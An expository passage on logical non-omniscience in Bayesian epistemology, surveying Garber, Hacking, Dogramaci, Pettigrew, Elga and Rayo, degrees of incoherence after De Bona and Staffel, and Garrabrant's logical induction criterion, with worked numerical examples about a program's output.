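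In his numerical example, a scientist is certain of some evidence and has a credence of 0.4 in a theory. The scientist also has a credence of 0.4 that the theory implies the evidence, and a credence of 0.3 that the theory is true and implies the evidence. On learning that the implication holds, the scientist raises their credence in the theory to 0.3/0.4, or 0.75.

Garber compares this with a looser method that he calls evolving probability. A scientist using this method does not assign a credence to the claim that the theory implies the evidence. On discovering that it does, the scientist sets the credence in the evidence given the theory to 1, and then restores coherence in some way. The method gives little guidance, because the scientist could restore coherence while raising, lowering or keeping the credence in the theory. It also fails in Einstein's case. He was already certain of the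 evidence, so his credence in it given the theory was already 1, and nothing needed to change.

Garber's method gives a definite answer only because the scientist starts with a definite credence that the theory is both true and implies the evidence. If that credence were 0.1 instead of 0.3, the same discovery would lower the credence in the theory from 0.4 to 0.25, and the condition on "implies" would still hold. Eells points out that Garber proves only that an increase is possible and does not argue that a scientist's credences should produce one.

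### Too much and too little

Eells agrees that the laws need weakening but thinks Garber draws the line between required and optional logical knowledge in the wrong place. The small language contains every sentence built from its units with "and", "or" and "not". Some of these are logical truths too long for anyone to recognise, but the reasoner must still be certain of them. However, the reasoner may doubt the obvious truth "everything that is red is red", which counts as a single unit because its logical form depends on the word "everything".

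Whether doubt about a sentence is acceptable can also depend on how the scientist enters it. If two sentences have the same complicated form, but the scientist enters one piece by piece and the other as a single unit, only the first must have credence 1. Skipper and Bjerring object more generally that people are ignorant of logic because they have limited time and mental resources for reasoning in the language they have, not because they think in a restricted language.

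Eells has the opposite complaint about Hacking, whose version of the Dutch book argument limits the bookmaker to what the reasoner knows, so the bookmaker cannot notice a fault in the reasoner's credences that the reasoner has missed. According to Eells, the theory therefore requires only that people not know they are incoherent. Garber had considered making coherence depend on a person's logical knowledge but decided against it, partly because too little of the mathematics of probability would still apply.

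The complaint is partly fair. Under this norm, a reasoner who has not noticed an obvious contradiction between two sentences is as free in setting credences as one who has missed a consequence that takes a thousand steps to find. But the norm does apply to someone who has ruled out the worlds where A and B are both true or both false, and who keeps credences of 0.8 and 0.6 in them out of inattention. Those credences break the norm because they do not sum to 1, even if the person never adds them up.

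Eells thinks that reasoners have to recognise simple logical facts but not complicated ones. He also suggests that rationality may come in degrees, depending on how complex a logical fact a person can recognise. He does not offer a measure of complexity.

### Whether anything is left of the requirements

Dogramaci argues that the requirements on credences disappear if they depend on a person's own view of what is possible. He is criticizing the philosopher Robbie Williams's version of the view, which replaces logical possibilities with "doxastic" ones, meaning whatever the person thinks might be the case. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of rain tomorrow, a 50% chance of snow, and a 75% chance of at least one of them. These credences look like a mistake if rain and snow exclude each other. But we can always say that this person thinks it might both rain and snow. Dogramaci thinks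 this more charitable description is always correct, so nobody could violate the requirements.

Pettigrew replies that even if there is no sentence of which everyone must be certain, it doesn't follow that nobody must be certain of anything. He has taught logic many times and has often proved that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he has ruled out every world where this fails. If a lapse left him with a credence of 0.5 in that implication, he would be irrational. He argues that ruling out worlds and setting credences are separate processes, so a person's credences may not reflect the worlds they have already ruled out.

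This reply works only if something other than the credences determines which worlds a person has ruled out. A proof on paper or a correct answer in class is some evidence that the person has ruled a world out. In harder cases, it may be unclear whether a reasoner with credences of 0.8 and 0.6 has failed to notice that A and B exclude each other, or has noticed but not acted on it. Williams suggested to Dogramaci that the logic a person accepts might limit what is possible for that person. But then someone who accepts ordinary logic and the axioms of arithmetic would also have to accept Fermat's last theorem, which brings back the original problem.

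Dogramaci proposes norms for reasoning as well as norms for credences at a moment. One of the reasoning norms applies to A and B. Someone who is thinking about several propositions, and who can know that exactly one is true, must use that knowledge to make their credences in them add up to 1. In his example, a detective knows that either the butler or the maid committed the murder, and that they did not do it together, so the detective's credences in the butler's guilt and the maid's guilt should add up to 1.

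The norm refers to what people *can* know, so they can't escape it by refusing to draw an easy conclusion. It applies to a reasoner who can see the last line of the code but has not thought about what it implies. However, Dogramaci does not define "can know". He relies on examples in which simple deductive steps count as knowable and theorems for which the person has no proof do not.

He also limits the requirements to matters that people are interested in, or ought to be. Here he follows the philosopher Gilbert Harman, who advised against cluttering the mind with trivial consequences. A reasoner about to bet on p(7) ought to be interested in whether both tickets can pay, but someone who will never use the program has no duty to think about it.

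### When it is worth thinking harder

One could object that Hacking's view rewards laziness, since a person who does no reasoning rules out few worlds and so has few requirements to meet. Pettigrew answers with Good's 1967 theorem on the value of information. According to the theorem, people who update by conditioning and then choose what looks best to them never expect to do worse by learning something for free before they choose. They expect to do better if what they learn might change their choice.

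The same calculation gives the value of running the program, which can then be compared with its cost. Suppose the reasoner has credences of 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B, and someone offers it a ticket on A for 0.60. If it buys without running the program, it expects to gain 0.10. If it runs the program first, it will buy only if A is true, so it has a 0.7 chance of gaining 0.40 and expects to gain 0.28. Running the program is therefore worth 0.18, and if it costs less than that, refusing to run it is irrational. When a person's credences fit several sets of weights, Pettigrew says that reasoning is required only if it is worth its cost under every set.

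This view explains why the same doubt can be irrational in one person and acceptable in another. A logic teacher who has worked through a derivation a hundred times can repeat it almost without effort, while a student may need an hour. Nobody has to decide in general which logical truths are obvious, because that depends on how much effort each person needs to reach them.

The calculation is less useful against overconfidence. Suppose the reasoner has a credence of 1 in A and 0 in B, even though it has ruled out neither. Personal Probabilism allows this, since the reasoner can assign all its credence to a single open world. It then expects to gain nothing from running the program, because it expects the answer to be A and would buy the ticket anyway. The reasoners who would benefit most from checking may therefore have no reason, given their own credences, to do so.

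### Keeping some logical competence

Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, explain why we cannot require a person with a single set of credences to see obvious implications and excuse them for missing the rest. Suppose each sentence in a chain obviously implies the next. If the person's credence never falls from one sentence to the next, it cannot fall from the first to the last, however far apart they are.

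A program's run is a chain of this kind. Each line of the record follows from earlier ones by a step that anyone can check, and the last line gives the output. A reasoner who was certain of the code and the input, and who respected every obvious step, would have to be certain of the output without running the program. Skipper and Bjerring reach the same conclusion by considering worlds. If a sentence is true in a world but one of its logical consequences is not, then some simple step in the proof connecting them fails in that world. A world in which every simple step holds therefore respects all of logic.

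Skipper and Bjerring conclude that logical competence is an ability to reason, and that conditions on a person's credences at one moment cannot capture it. They allow any incomplete or inconsistent list of sentences to count as a world. They represent a person's ability by n, the number of inference steps the person can perform. For example, if the only rule lets someone infer X from "X and Y", getting from "(X and Y) and (X and Y)" to X takes two steps, which is beyond a person whose n is 1.

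The credence that a person is in a position to reach in a sentence is the total weight of the open worlds from which the sentence follows within n steps. Suppose that every open world includes the code, that seeing that p outputs 0 or 1 and never both takes two steps, and that working out p(7) takes 500. A reasoner who can manage 20 steps is in a position to become certain that exactly one of A and B is true, but not of A. A person who can perform 20 steps may be unable to perform 40, so small steps do not add up to omniscience.

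A drawback of this view is that it places almost no restrictions on the credences a person has before reasoning. It allows credences of 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B even for a reasoner who is one step away from seeing that A and B exclude each other. The model can show that the reasoner could have noticed this, but not that the reasoner should have. Another drawback is that a step of reasoning only adds sentences to a world and leaves the world's weight unchanged, so it can raise a credence but never lower one. Lowering the credence in A from 0.8 to 0.7 therefore also requires ruling out worlds. Pettigrew regards the two accounts as complementary, since Skipper and Bjerring's describes how a person arrives at a logical discovery and his own describes how to update on it.

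Elga and Rayo instead give up the assumption that a person has only one set of credences. They imagine two people trying to complete a six-letter English word that ends in "MT". Both know the word "dreamt" and can spell it, but only one thinks of it. The other has the information for the purpose of writing an essay but not for solving the puzzle. Elga and Rayo represent such a person with a table in which each row describes a situation and gives the credences that guide the person's choices in it.

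The running example fits this picture well, because the reasoner reached its two credences by different lines of thought on different occasions. It may have had credences of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B while comparing p with similar programs, and 0.4 in A and 0.6 in B on the other occasion. Each pair adds up to 1, and the sum of 1.4 appears only when someone adds the 0.8 from one occasion to the 0.6 from the other.

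Instead of omniscience, Elga and Rayo require that in each situation a person's credences respect the obvious logical connections between the sentences the person is attending to. As the person's attention shifts, they learn how more sentences are connected and update the whole table. In one example, Moriarty arranges for Watson to be offered a £5 bet that pays £100 if a very complicated sentence about sun and wind is true. The sentence is a contradiction, but Watson can't see this at once. He works through it part by part until his credence that it is true reaches 0 in every row, and then declines the bet. Elga and Rayo treat each step as a choice about what to think about next, which is rational if it has the highest expected value.

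This makes the reasoner's credences respect the obvious connections between the sentences it is attending to in each situation, but it does not protect the reasoner from losing money on bets made in different situations. A bookmaker could sell it a ticket on A for 0.80 in one situation and a ticket on B for 0.60 in the next. Both prices would be fair by the reasoner's credences at the time, yet it would lose 0.40 overall. It would avoid the loss only if the second offer made it think of the first.

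The requirement is also too strict in some situations. Elga and Rayo credit Dogramaci with the example of a poker player who is considering whether the next card will be an ace and whether it will be a heart. The player correctly assigns 4/52 to an ace, 13/52 to a heart and 1/52 to the ace of hearts. Under the requirement, the player's credence in "an ace or a heart" must then be exactly 16/52, but few people would call a player irrational for being slightly off. Elga and Rayo accept that their model is too simple here, and expect an accurate account of what is obvious to people to be too messy to state concisely. They also acknowledge a threat of regress, since a person deciding whether to think about something may first have to think about whether that decision is worth the effort.

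### Many permitted credences

All these proposals allow uncertainty about p(7), but they put few limits on how uncertain the reasoner should be. If the four worlds in the table are all open, every pair of credences between 0 and 1 is a weighted average of the truth values in those worlds. Personal Probabilism therefore allows 0.8 and 0.6, but also 0.01 and 0.02, or 0.99 and 0.99. Once the reasoner discovers that exactly one of the sentences is true, its credences must add up to 1, but 0.01 and 0.99 are as acceptable as 0.7 and 0.3.

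Conditioning does not narrow the choice much, because it only carries forward the reasoner's initial weights. If those were unreasonable, the credences after the discovery will usually be unreasonable too. Dogramaci's norm requires the detective's credences to add up to 1, but does not determine which suspect the detective should favour.

A defender can reply that the ordinary laws of probability are just as permissive about empirical matters, since they don't determine how confident anyone should be of rain. Many Bayesians therefore add further principles, and a follower of Hacking could do the same. But those principles would have to explain how unfinished reasoning supports one credence more than another. The reasoner favoured A after comparing p with similar programs, and that comparison ruled out no worlds, because p can behave differently from programs that resemble it. Even if nine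 out of ten similar programs output 0 on the input 7, nothing in Personal Probabilism makes a credence of 0.9 in A better than one of 0.01 until the reasoner runs p.

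## The view that incoherence is a fault that comes in degrees

Hacking's norm and the ordinary laws of probability both classify credences only as acceptable or unacceptable. In *Updating Incoherent Credences*, De Bona and Staffel (2021) defend a version of the graded view, on which imperfect reasoners should come as close to coherence as they can. On this view, credences of 0.8 and 0.3 are a smaller fault than credences of 0.8 and 0.6. They point out that people's credences are often incoherent, sometimes slightly and sometimes severely, and that standard Bayesian theories barely address the difference.

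De Bona and Staffel ask what it means to approximate coherence and why anyone should want to. They identify something valuable about coherent credences, such as safety from Dutch books, and then look for a measure of distance from coherence on which each step closer brings more of that benefit.

### Distances and guaranteed losses

One family of measures treats a set of credences as a point in space and asks how far it is from the nearest coherent point. If d is a way of measuring distance, the incoherence of credences c is

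I(c) = the smallest value of d(c, c*) for any coherent c*.

With straight-line distance, the coherent pair nearest to 0.8 and 0.6 is 0.6 and 0.4, as in the accuracy argument. Each credence changes by 0.2, so the distance is the square root of 0.08, or about 0.28. Adding up the changes instead gives 0.40.

The other family starts from the Dutch book. A bookmaker can always double the reasoner's loss by doubling the bets, so the size of the loss means nothing until we compare it with the size of the bets. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, divide the largest loss that a bookmaker can guarantee by some measure of how much betting it took. For a single bet, this can be the most the reasoner could lose, the most the bookmaker could lose, or the stake, which for a ticket is the prize. For several bets, they take either the sum of these amounts or the largest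 of them. This makes six measures in all. Three of them appear below, with the two distances:

| Measure | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.8 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| Sum of the changes | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sure loss relative to the largest stake | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Sure loss relative to the sum of the stakes | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Sure loss relative to the most the reasoner could lose on each ticket, added up | 0.29 | 0.09 |

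The second and third rows match because of a general result that De Bona and Staffel report. For any finite set of credences, the largest sure loss from bets with stakes of at most 1 equals the smallest total change that would make the credences coherent. If a reasoner moves 0.1 closer to coherence by this measure, its largest sure loss also falls by 0.1.

The measures disagree in other cases. Suppose the reasoner makes the same mistake about a hundred different outputs of p, with credences of 0.8 and 0.6 each time. The sure loss is still 0.20 relative to the sum of the stakes, because both are a hundred times larger, but it rises from 0.40 to 40 relative to the largest stake. De Bona and Staffel prefer the second result because a measure of a person's overall incoherence should not depend only on the worst part of it. Staffel (2015), in *Measuring the overall incoherence of credence functions*,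 had already argued for a Dutch book measure and a matching distance measure for the same reason.

Schervish and colleagues also applied their measures to ordinary statistical practice. Suppose a statistician must decide from a noisy measurement whether a quantity is 0 or 1, and always uses the best test that wrongly rejects 0 only 5% of the time. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, this is the right test for someone with a credence of 0.76 that the quantity is 0, but when the standard deviation is 2, the matching credence is 0.67. The amount of noise is no evidence about the quantity, so the credence should be the same in both cases. A bookmaker who trades on the mismatch can guarantee a gain of about 8 cents for every dollar the statistician stands to lose. By the same measure, the rate for credences of 0.8 and 0.6 is 29 cents.

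### Whether coming closer pays

A reasoner that cannot make its credences fully coherent may still be able to make them less incoherent. Moving from (0.8, 0.6) halfway to (0.6, 0.4) gives (0.7, 0.5). This reduces the squared error from 0.40 to 0.34 if A is true, and from 0.80 to 0.74 if B is true. The sure loss on a pair of tickets falls from 0.40 to 0.20. Konek's *Degrees of incoherence, Dutch bookability & guidance value* describes the general result from Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* that any incoherent credences can be nudged towards coherence in some way that is sure to make them more accurate and less open to Dutch books.

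The result covers only some ways of reducing incoherence. Every measure in the table ranks 0.8 and 0.3 as less incoherent than 0.8 and 0.6. But if B is true, 0.8 and 0.3 have the larger squared error, 1.13 compared with 0.80.

In one sense, 0.8 and 0.3 are still the smaller fault. Replacing 0.8 and 0.6 with 0.6 and 0.4 reduces the squared error by 0.08 in both cases, and no other pair guarantees a larger reduction. (If one did, someone with credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would expect that pair to be more accurate than their own, which is impossible under squared error.) For 0.8 and 0.3, the largest guaranteed reduction is only 0.005, from moving to 0.75 and 0.25. So the more incoherent reasoner is passing up a larger guaranteed improvement.

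Passing up less may not make someone a better reasoner, though it seems natural to say it does, just as wasting a dollar seems less foolish than wasting a hundred. A person who wastes only a dollar may still end up poorer than one who wastes a hundred, and a person who cares only about accuracy may not want to accept less accurate credences in exchange for passing up less.

### Three repairs

Suppose the reasoner notices that exactly one of A and B is true and wants to correct its credences of 0.8 and 0.6. It could move to the nearest point, or it could rescale, dividing both credences by 1.4. It could also condition on the discovery, which gave 0.7 and 0.3 with the weights in the four-world table. All three repairs produce credences that sum to 1, but they preserve different things:

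| Repair | Credences in A and B | What stays the same | Squared error if A is true | Squared error if B is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 and 0.6 | | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Nearest point | 0.6 and 0.4 | the difference of 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Rescaling | 0.57 and 0.43 | the ratio of 4 to 3 | 0.37 | 0.65 |
| Conditioning | 0.7 and 0.3 | the relative weights of "only A" and "only B" | 0.18 | 0.98 |

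Moving to the nearest point makes sense if the reasoner has overstated both credences by the same amount, and rescaling makes sense if it has overstated them in the same proportion. The choice matters more when there are more than two possible outputs. Suppose the reasoner also has a credence of 0.05 that p will output 2. The nearest coherent credences to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.05 are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Moving to them makes the reasoner certain that p will not output 2, although it has learned nothing about that output. Rescaling would leave it with a credence of about 0.03.

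Conditioning is the only one of the three that can leave the reasoner less accurate than before, since its error is 0.98 if B is true. But unlike the others, it uses how the reasoner had spread its confidence over the four worlds, which the two credences don't show. Pettigrew's rule, which excluded the nearest point, also excludes rescaling, because it requires a new credence in A of at least 2/3. But the rule assumes that the reasoner had taken seriously the possibility that A and B were both true. If the reasoner had ruled that out long ago and set its credences carelessly, it may have no weights over the four worlds to preserve.

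De Bona and Staffel's preferred measure, the sum of the changes, ranks every pair from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.8 and 0.2 as equally close to the reasoner's credences, since each requires changes that add up to 0.40. All three repairs fall in this range, so the measure doesn't decide between them. Squared distance ranks the nearest point first, while the measure in the last row of the first table ranks rescaling first. A defender of the graded view therefore can't identify the one correct repair just by measuring the fault, because the result may depend on which measure is used.

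De Bona and Staffel accept this flexibility. They intend their standard for people who don't know where their incoherence came from, and so have reason to change their opinions as little as possible. Someone who discovers the source should correct that mistake, even if this means a larger change. If the reasoner finds that it favoured A only because it misread the outputs of the similar programs, the reasoner may be right to move to 0.3 and 0.7, which is outside the range.

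### Savage's digit as a constant

All these figures treat both outputs of p as possible. The ranking can change on the strict reading, which counts only the actual output. Suppose p in fact outputs 1, so that the only coherent credences are 0 in A and 1 in B. By the sum of the changes, 0.8 and 0.6 are then 1.2 away from coherence, while 0.8 and 0.3 are 1.5 away. The second pair, which earlier seemed less incoherent, is now the more incoherent of the two, and the reasoner can't discover this without running p.

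The same difficulty arises for Savage's remote digit of pi. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) develop a proposal they made in 2012 and ask how to represent uncertainty so that a person can learn merely by thinking or computing. They discuss two existing replies to Savage. One allows a person to have opinions about some sentences but not about everything that can be built from them. The other is Good's "Statistician's Stooge", an assistant who withholds information so that the statistician can treat the digit like any other unknown number. The drawback is that the statistician no longer uses all the available evidence.

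Their alternative, which they call "a modest proposal", is to use rates of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. In de Finetti's betting game, a digit of pi is a constant, so every price for it except the true value is incoherent. We can accept that these prices are incoherent and ask how incoherent they are, instead of redefining coherence to make them acceptable.

The degree of incoherence depends heavily on how it is measured. Suppose the digit is not a 7. Someone who pays 0.10 for a ticket on 7 loses all of it, and so does someone who pays 0.90. If each loss is divided by the most that person could lose, both have the maximum rate of 1. Schervish and colleagues note that dividing by the stake avoids this result, because the rates are then 0.10 and 0.90.

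Measuring against the largest stake still does not explain why 1/10 is a sensible credence for each digit. The credence in the true digit is 0.9 too low and the credences in the other nine are each 0.1 too high, for a total of 1.8. A person who instead picks a digit at random and becomes certain of it has a total of 0 if right and 2 if wrong, which averages 1.8. By this measure, guessing is no worse on average than spreading credence evenly. Squared error favors the even spread, as expected, with a score of 0.90 compared with an average of 1.80 for guessing. This supports Konek's suggestion that proper scoring rules, such as squared error, should replace measures of Dutch book loss in explaining why it is good to be less incoherent.

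Rates of incoherence can also guide a person who has to give an opinion on something new. Schervish and colleagues worked out which new prices leave the rate unchanged. Suppose the reasoner, with its credences of 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, has to price a contract that pays 1 if p outputs 0 and 3 if it outputs 1. It might multiply each payment by its credence and add the results, which would be correct if its credences were coherent. This gives 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.60. But by their formula for losses relative to the most the reasoner could lose, only prices from 1.40 to 2.20 leave its rate at 0.29. At 2.60, a bookmaker can sell it the contract and two tickets on A, for a certain loss of 1.20 out of a possible 3.20, which raises the rate to about 0.38.

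Staffel has a similar result for credences. A reasoner can always add a credence in a new sentence without increasing the largest sure loss, provided the new credence fits one of the nearest coherent sets. Take the sentence C, "p(7) is even". Since p outputs 0 or 1, C is true exactly when A is. The reasoner can give C any credence from 0.4 to 0.8 without making its incoherence worse by this measure. A credence of 0.5 is allowed because it fits the coherent pair 0.5 and 0.5, which is as close to the reasoner's credences as any other coherent pair. Yet the reasoner has a credence of 0.8 in A, and A implies C. Not increasing one's incoherence is therefore a weak requirement, since it does not guarantee that a new credence fits well with each of the old ones.

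### When learning changes the degree

*Approximate Coherentism and Luck* (Babic, 2022) objects that degrees of incoherence can depend on luck. People who update their credences in the usual Bayesian way may become more or less incoherent depending on what they happen to observe. A judgment about which of them is more rational may therefore change for reasons unrelated to how well they reason.

An example shows how this can happen. Let E be the sentence "a student wrote p", and suppose the reasoner has these credences:

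| Sentence | Credence |
|---|---|
| E | 0.10 |
| A and E | 0.08 |
| B and E | 0.06 |
| not-E | 0.90 |
| A and not-E | 0.45 |
| B and not-E | 0.45 |

Because exactly one of A and B is true, the credences in "A and E" and "B and E" should add up to the credence in E. They add up to 0.14, which is 0.04 too much. The credences involving not-E add up correctly.

If the reasoner learns that E is true, it divides its credences in "A and E" and "B and E" by 0.10, which gives new credences of 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B. The excess grows from 0.04 to 0.40. If it learns that E is false, it divides 0.45 by 0.90 and has a credence of 0.5 in each sentence, so there is no excess. The reasoner uses the same rule in both cases and has no control over who wrote the program.

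A second reasoner has credences in A and B that are 10% too high whoever wrote p. Its credences are 0.055 in "A and E" and in "B and E", and 0.495 in "A and not-E" and in "B and not-E". Its total excess is 0.10, so it starts out more incoherent than the first reasoner. Whether it learns E or not-E, its credences in A and B are then 0.55 each, so its excess is still 0.10. If a student wrote p, the first reasoner is now four times as incoherent as the second. If not, the first reasoner is now coherent, while the second is still incoherent.

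De Bona and Staffel reply to Babic by rejecting the rule for updating. Dividing by the credence in E is right for coherent people, but they see no reason to assume it is also right for incoherent ones. They consider a person's present credences and plans for responding to evidence together, and measure the largest sure loss from bets made before and after learning, with stakes of at most 1. A good plan does not increase the sure loss that the present credences already allow. They call this property *tolerant conditionalization*, and for coherent people it is the same as the usual rule.

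They illustrate it with two people, Jane and Clara, who have the same incoherent credences: 0.4 in "X and Y", 0.4 in "not-X and Y", 0.9 in Y and 0.1 in not-Y. A bookmaker can already guarantee that either of them loses 0.10. Jane plans to have a credence of 0.5 in X if she learns Y, which adds nothing to the guaranteed loss. Clara plans a credence of 0.3, which raises it to 0.23. Any planned credence between 4/9 and 5/9 would have been as good as Jane's.

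In the student example, the reasoner's present credences allow a sure loss of 0.04. If it follows the usual rule and plans credences of 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B on learning E, the sure loss doubles to 0.08. It can avoid the increase by planning any credence in A from 0.4 to 0.8 and giving the rest to B. Both observations then lead to coherent credences, and the reversal that worried Babic does not occur.

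This answers the objection as it stands, but it limits the use of degrees of incoherence. If a good update always removes the incoherence, the degrees can compare people's credences before they learn and the quality of their plans, but they have no use after someone has followed a good plan. De Bona and Staffel don't expect people to manage this. They offer tolerant conditionalization as a way to evaluate updates rather than as advice a person could follow directly, and say that plans can be better or worse depending on how much they add to the sure loss. They also observe that people update incoherent credences all the time without becoming increasingly incoherent, which suggests that some such updates are better than others.

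A defender who keeps the usual rule can also answer that learning E exposes an old mistake without adding a new one. The reasoner has a credence of 0.10 in E, and its excess is 0.40 if E is true and 0 if E is false. The expected excess is therefore 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04, which is exactly the excess before it learned anything. The reasoner was always disposed to overrate A and B if a student wrote the program, and the original excess was small only because it thought this unlikely. On this account, learning not-E makes the mistake irrelevant but doesn't correct it.

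This explains the change, but it also means that Babic is partly right. The degree of incoherence in someone's present credences is not a reliable guide to how well they reason, since the first reasoner can become perfectly coherent just by learning that no student wrote p. To tell whether it understands that A and B exclude each other, we would also have to look at its credences about other programs, including ones that students wrote.

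## The view that a reasoner need only be safe from endless exploitation

A reasoner's credences about one program may not show how well it understands programs in general. Garrabrant and colleagues assess the whole series of credences a reasoner has as it keeps thinking. They require only that no efficient bettor can exploit the series endlessly.

This condition is called the logical induction criterion, and it remains the standard formulation. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states it in almost the same words and suggests a use similar to the running example. A program deciding whether to cooperate with another may be able to read the other's code but not yet have a proof of what the other will do. Until it has one, it needs a degree of confidence that the other will cooperate.

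### A new list of prices each day

Each day, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the reasoner states its credences, and anyone may buy tickets from it or sell tickets to it at the matching prices, as in the Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues call the sequence of daily prices a market. They require it to be computable, which means that a single program must be able to work out any day's prices from the day's number.

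The reason for insisting on stated prices is that it can be hard to say what a reasoner already knows. Most people know that "1+1 is even" is true, but if the same sentence has fourteen 1s, they have to stop and count. It is hard to say whether they knew the answer before counting. Schwarz's view that a reasoner already has the information that settles p(7) raises the same difficulty. Stated prices avoid it because they show what the reasoner has worked out by a given day, not what it could work out with more time.

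### What has been proved so far

The reasoner learns logical facts from a deductive process, a computable procedure that releases a finite list of sentences each day and never withdraws any. For example, on day n it might release every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a shared database.

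A world here is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it follows the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence released by day n true. A plausible world may still be logically impossible, because sentences that begin with "for every" or "there is" count as single units, much like the units on Garber's calculator. A world can therefore assign true to a general claim and false to one of its instances until the process releases the sentence that connects them.

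Suppose the deductive process releases "exactly one of A and B is true" on day 10, and A itself on day 41:

| Days | Released about p(7) | Plausible combinations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 9 | nothing | both true, only A, only B, neither |
| 10 to 40 | exactly one of A and B is true | only A, only B |
| 41 onwards | A is true | only A |

A follower of Hacking would start from these same four combinations. But personally possible worlds depend on what the reasoner has ruled out, which led Dogramaci to object that a charitable interpreter could excuse any credences. Plausible worlds depend only on the deductive process, so from day 10 a reasoner cannot defend its credences by saying that, for all it knows, A and B are both true.

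### Traders

A trader is a betting strategy. Each day it produces a formula that turns all prices up to and including that day's into orders to buy or sell tickets. The orders go through at the reasoner's prices, so every trade is fair by the reasoner's credences at the time.

In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a trader buys four tickets on "1+1=2" at 0.90 in one day and sells three on "1+1≠2" at 0.05. It also sells one ticket at 0.98 on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It pays a net 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = 2.47. Suppose the deductive process has released "1+1=2" but nothing that settles the conjecture. In plausible worlds where the conjecture is false, the trader's holdings are worth 4, so it has gained 1.53. In plausible worlds where the conjecture is true, the trader owes 1 on the ticket it sold, so its holdings are worth 3 and it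 has gained 0.53.

The formulas must be continuous, meaning that a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the orders. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore limit the formulas to prices, fractions, addition, multiplication, taking the larger of two numbers, and a form of division that never divides by less than 1. These are enough for many useful strategies. For example, one trader compares the price of A with the price of "not-not-A", then buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, in an amount equal to the difference. If the prices are 0.5 and 0.7, it buys 0.2 of a ticket on A and sells 0.2 of a ticket on "not-not-A", for a gain of 0.04. It makes this gain in every plausible world, whether or not A is true, and the strategy doesn't depend on what A is about.

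Only efficiently computable traders count. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it takes to produce its formula on day n is bounded by a polynomial in n, such as n² or 5n³ + 100. Its computing time can grow every day but cannot double every day. Polynomials were chosen partly for convenience. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit, such as a multiple of n², would give a less demanding criterion that a reasoner could meet with less computation.

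### Exploitation

Suppose a reasoner prices "1+1=2" at 0.5 forever, a trader buys one ticket on it every day, and the deductive process releases the sentence on day 10. By the end of day 9 the trader has spent 4.50, all of which it loses in the plausible worlds where "1+1=2" is false. From day 10, every ticket is worth 1 in every plausible world, so the trader is ahead by 0.50 for each day it has traded. Its gains are 5 on day 10 and 500 on day 1,000, and they keep growing without limit even though it never risked more than 4.50.

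The general definition uses a trader's net worth, which is its cash plus the value of its tickets in some world. A trader *exploits* the reasoner if the set of numbers

{ net worth on day n in world W : n is any day, and W is plausible on day n }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. A logical inductor is a computable series of credences that no efficiently computable trader exploits. In Garrabrant and colleagues' slides the criterion takes one line: if there is a limit to how much a trader might have lost, there is also a limit to how much it might have gained.

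The lower bound excludes traders who succeed only by risking more and more. A trader might buy 10 tickets on A and resell them at a higher price, then do the same with 100 tickets, then with 1,000. It profits from every batch, but before it resells the tickets, there may be a plausible world where A is false and they are worthless, and the possible loss grows with the size of the batch. This trader does not exploit the reasoner, although a more cautious one who traded a single ticket over and over might.

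Net worth counts tickets that may never pay out. Suppose the theory proves "X or Y" but neither X nor Y. A trader buys ten tickets on X at 0.20 and ten on Y at 0.30, for 5 in all. After the deductive process releases "X or Y", the twenty tickets are worth at least 10 in every plausible world, so the trader has gained at least 5, even though the process will never release either X or Y by itself. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat the purchase without end. Garrabrant and colleagues count this as exploitation because the two prices are plainly too low together, whatever the right price of each.

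A trader can exploit the reasoner without being sure of any gain. Suppose a sentence is never settled, and its price keeps falling towards 0. The trader buys one ticket at a price of at most 1/2, another at 1/4 or less, another at 1/8 or less, and so on. It never spends more than 1 in total, but it collects tickets without limit, and there is always a plausible world in which they are all worth 1.

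Suppose the reasoner has credences of 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B, and every day a trader sells it one ticket on each for a total of 1.40. Until day 10 there is a plausible world where both tickets pay and the trader loses 0.60 a day, so it can have lost at most 5.40 by the end of day 9. From day 10 it has gained 0.40 for every day of trading, including the first nine. The trader exploits the reasoner if the reasoner keeps these credences forever, but the trader's gain stops at 16 if the reasoner corrects them on day 41, when the deductive process releases A.

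### A weaker ban on Dutch books

A full ban on Dutch books requires logical omniscience, a point that *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits to Eells. Hacking and Eells both wanted a weaker ban, and the logical induction criterion weakens it in two ways.

The criterion allows finite losses. A reasoner who prices "1+1=2" at 0.5 for a million days and at 1 from then on loses up to 500,000 to a trader who buys one ticket a day, but that trader does not count as exploiting the reasoner. We therefore cannot use the criterion to decide whether credences of 0.8 and 0.6 are acceptable today, only whether a reasoner may continue in some such way forever. The other three views are all attempts to settle whether today's credences are acceptable.

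The criterion also ignores traders that need too much computing time. This doesn't matter for a single sentence, because a strategy can have a fact built into it. If p outputs 0 on input 7, a trader that simply buys a ticket on A every day is efficient, even if p takes a billion years to run. The limit matters for endless series of sentences. Suppose each day n brings a new pair of sentences, "p(n)=0" and "p(n)=1", and p takes 2ⁿ steps on input n. No finite list of built-in facts covers all the outputs, and a trader that runs p each day soon exceeds the limit. A reasoner with credences near 0.5 in these sentences may therefore be safe, unless there is a quicker way to predict p.

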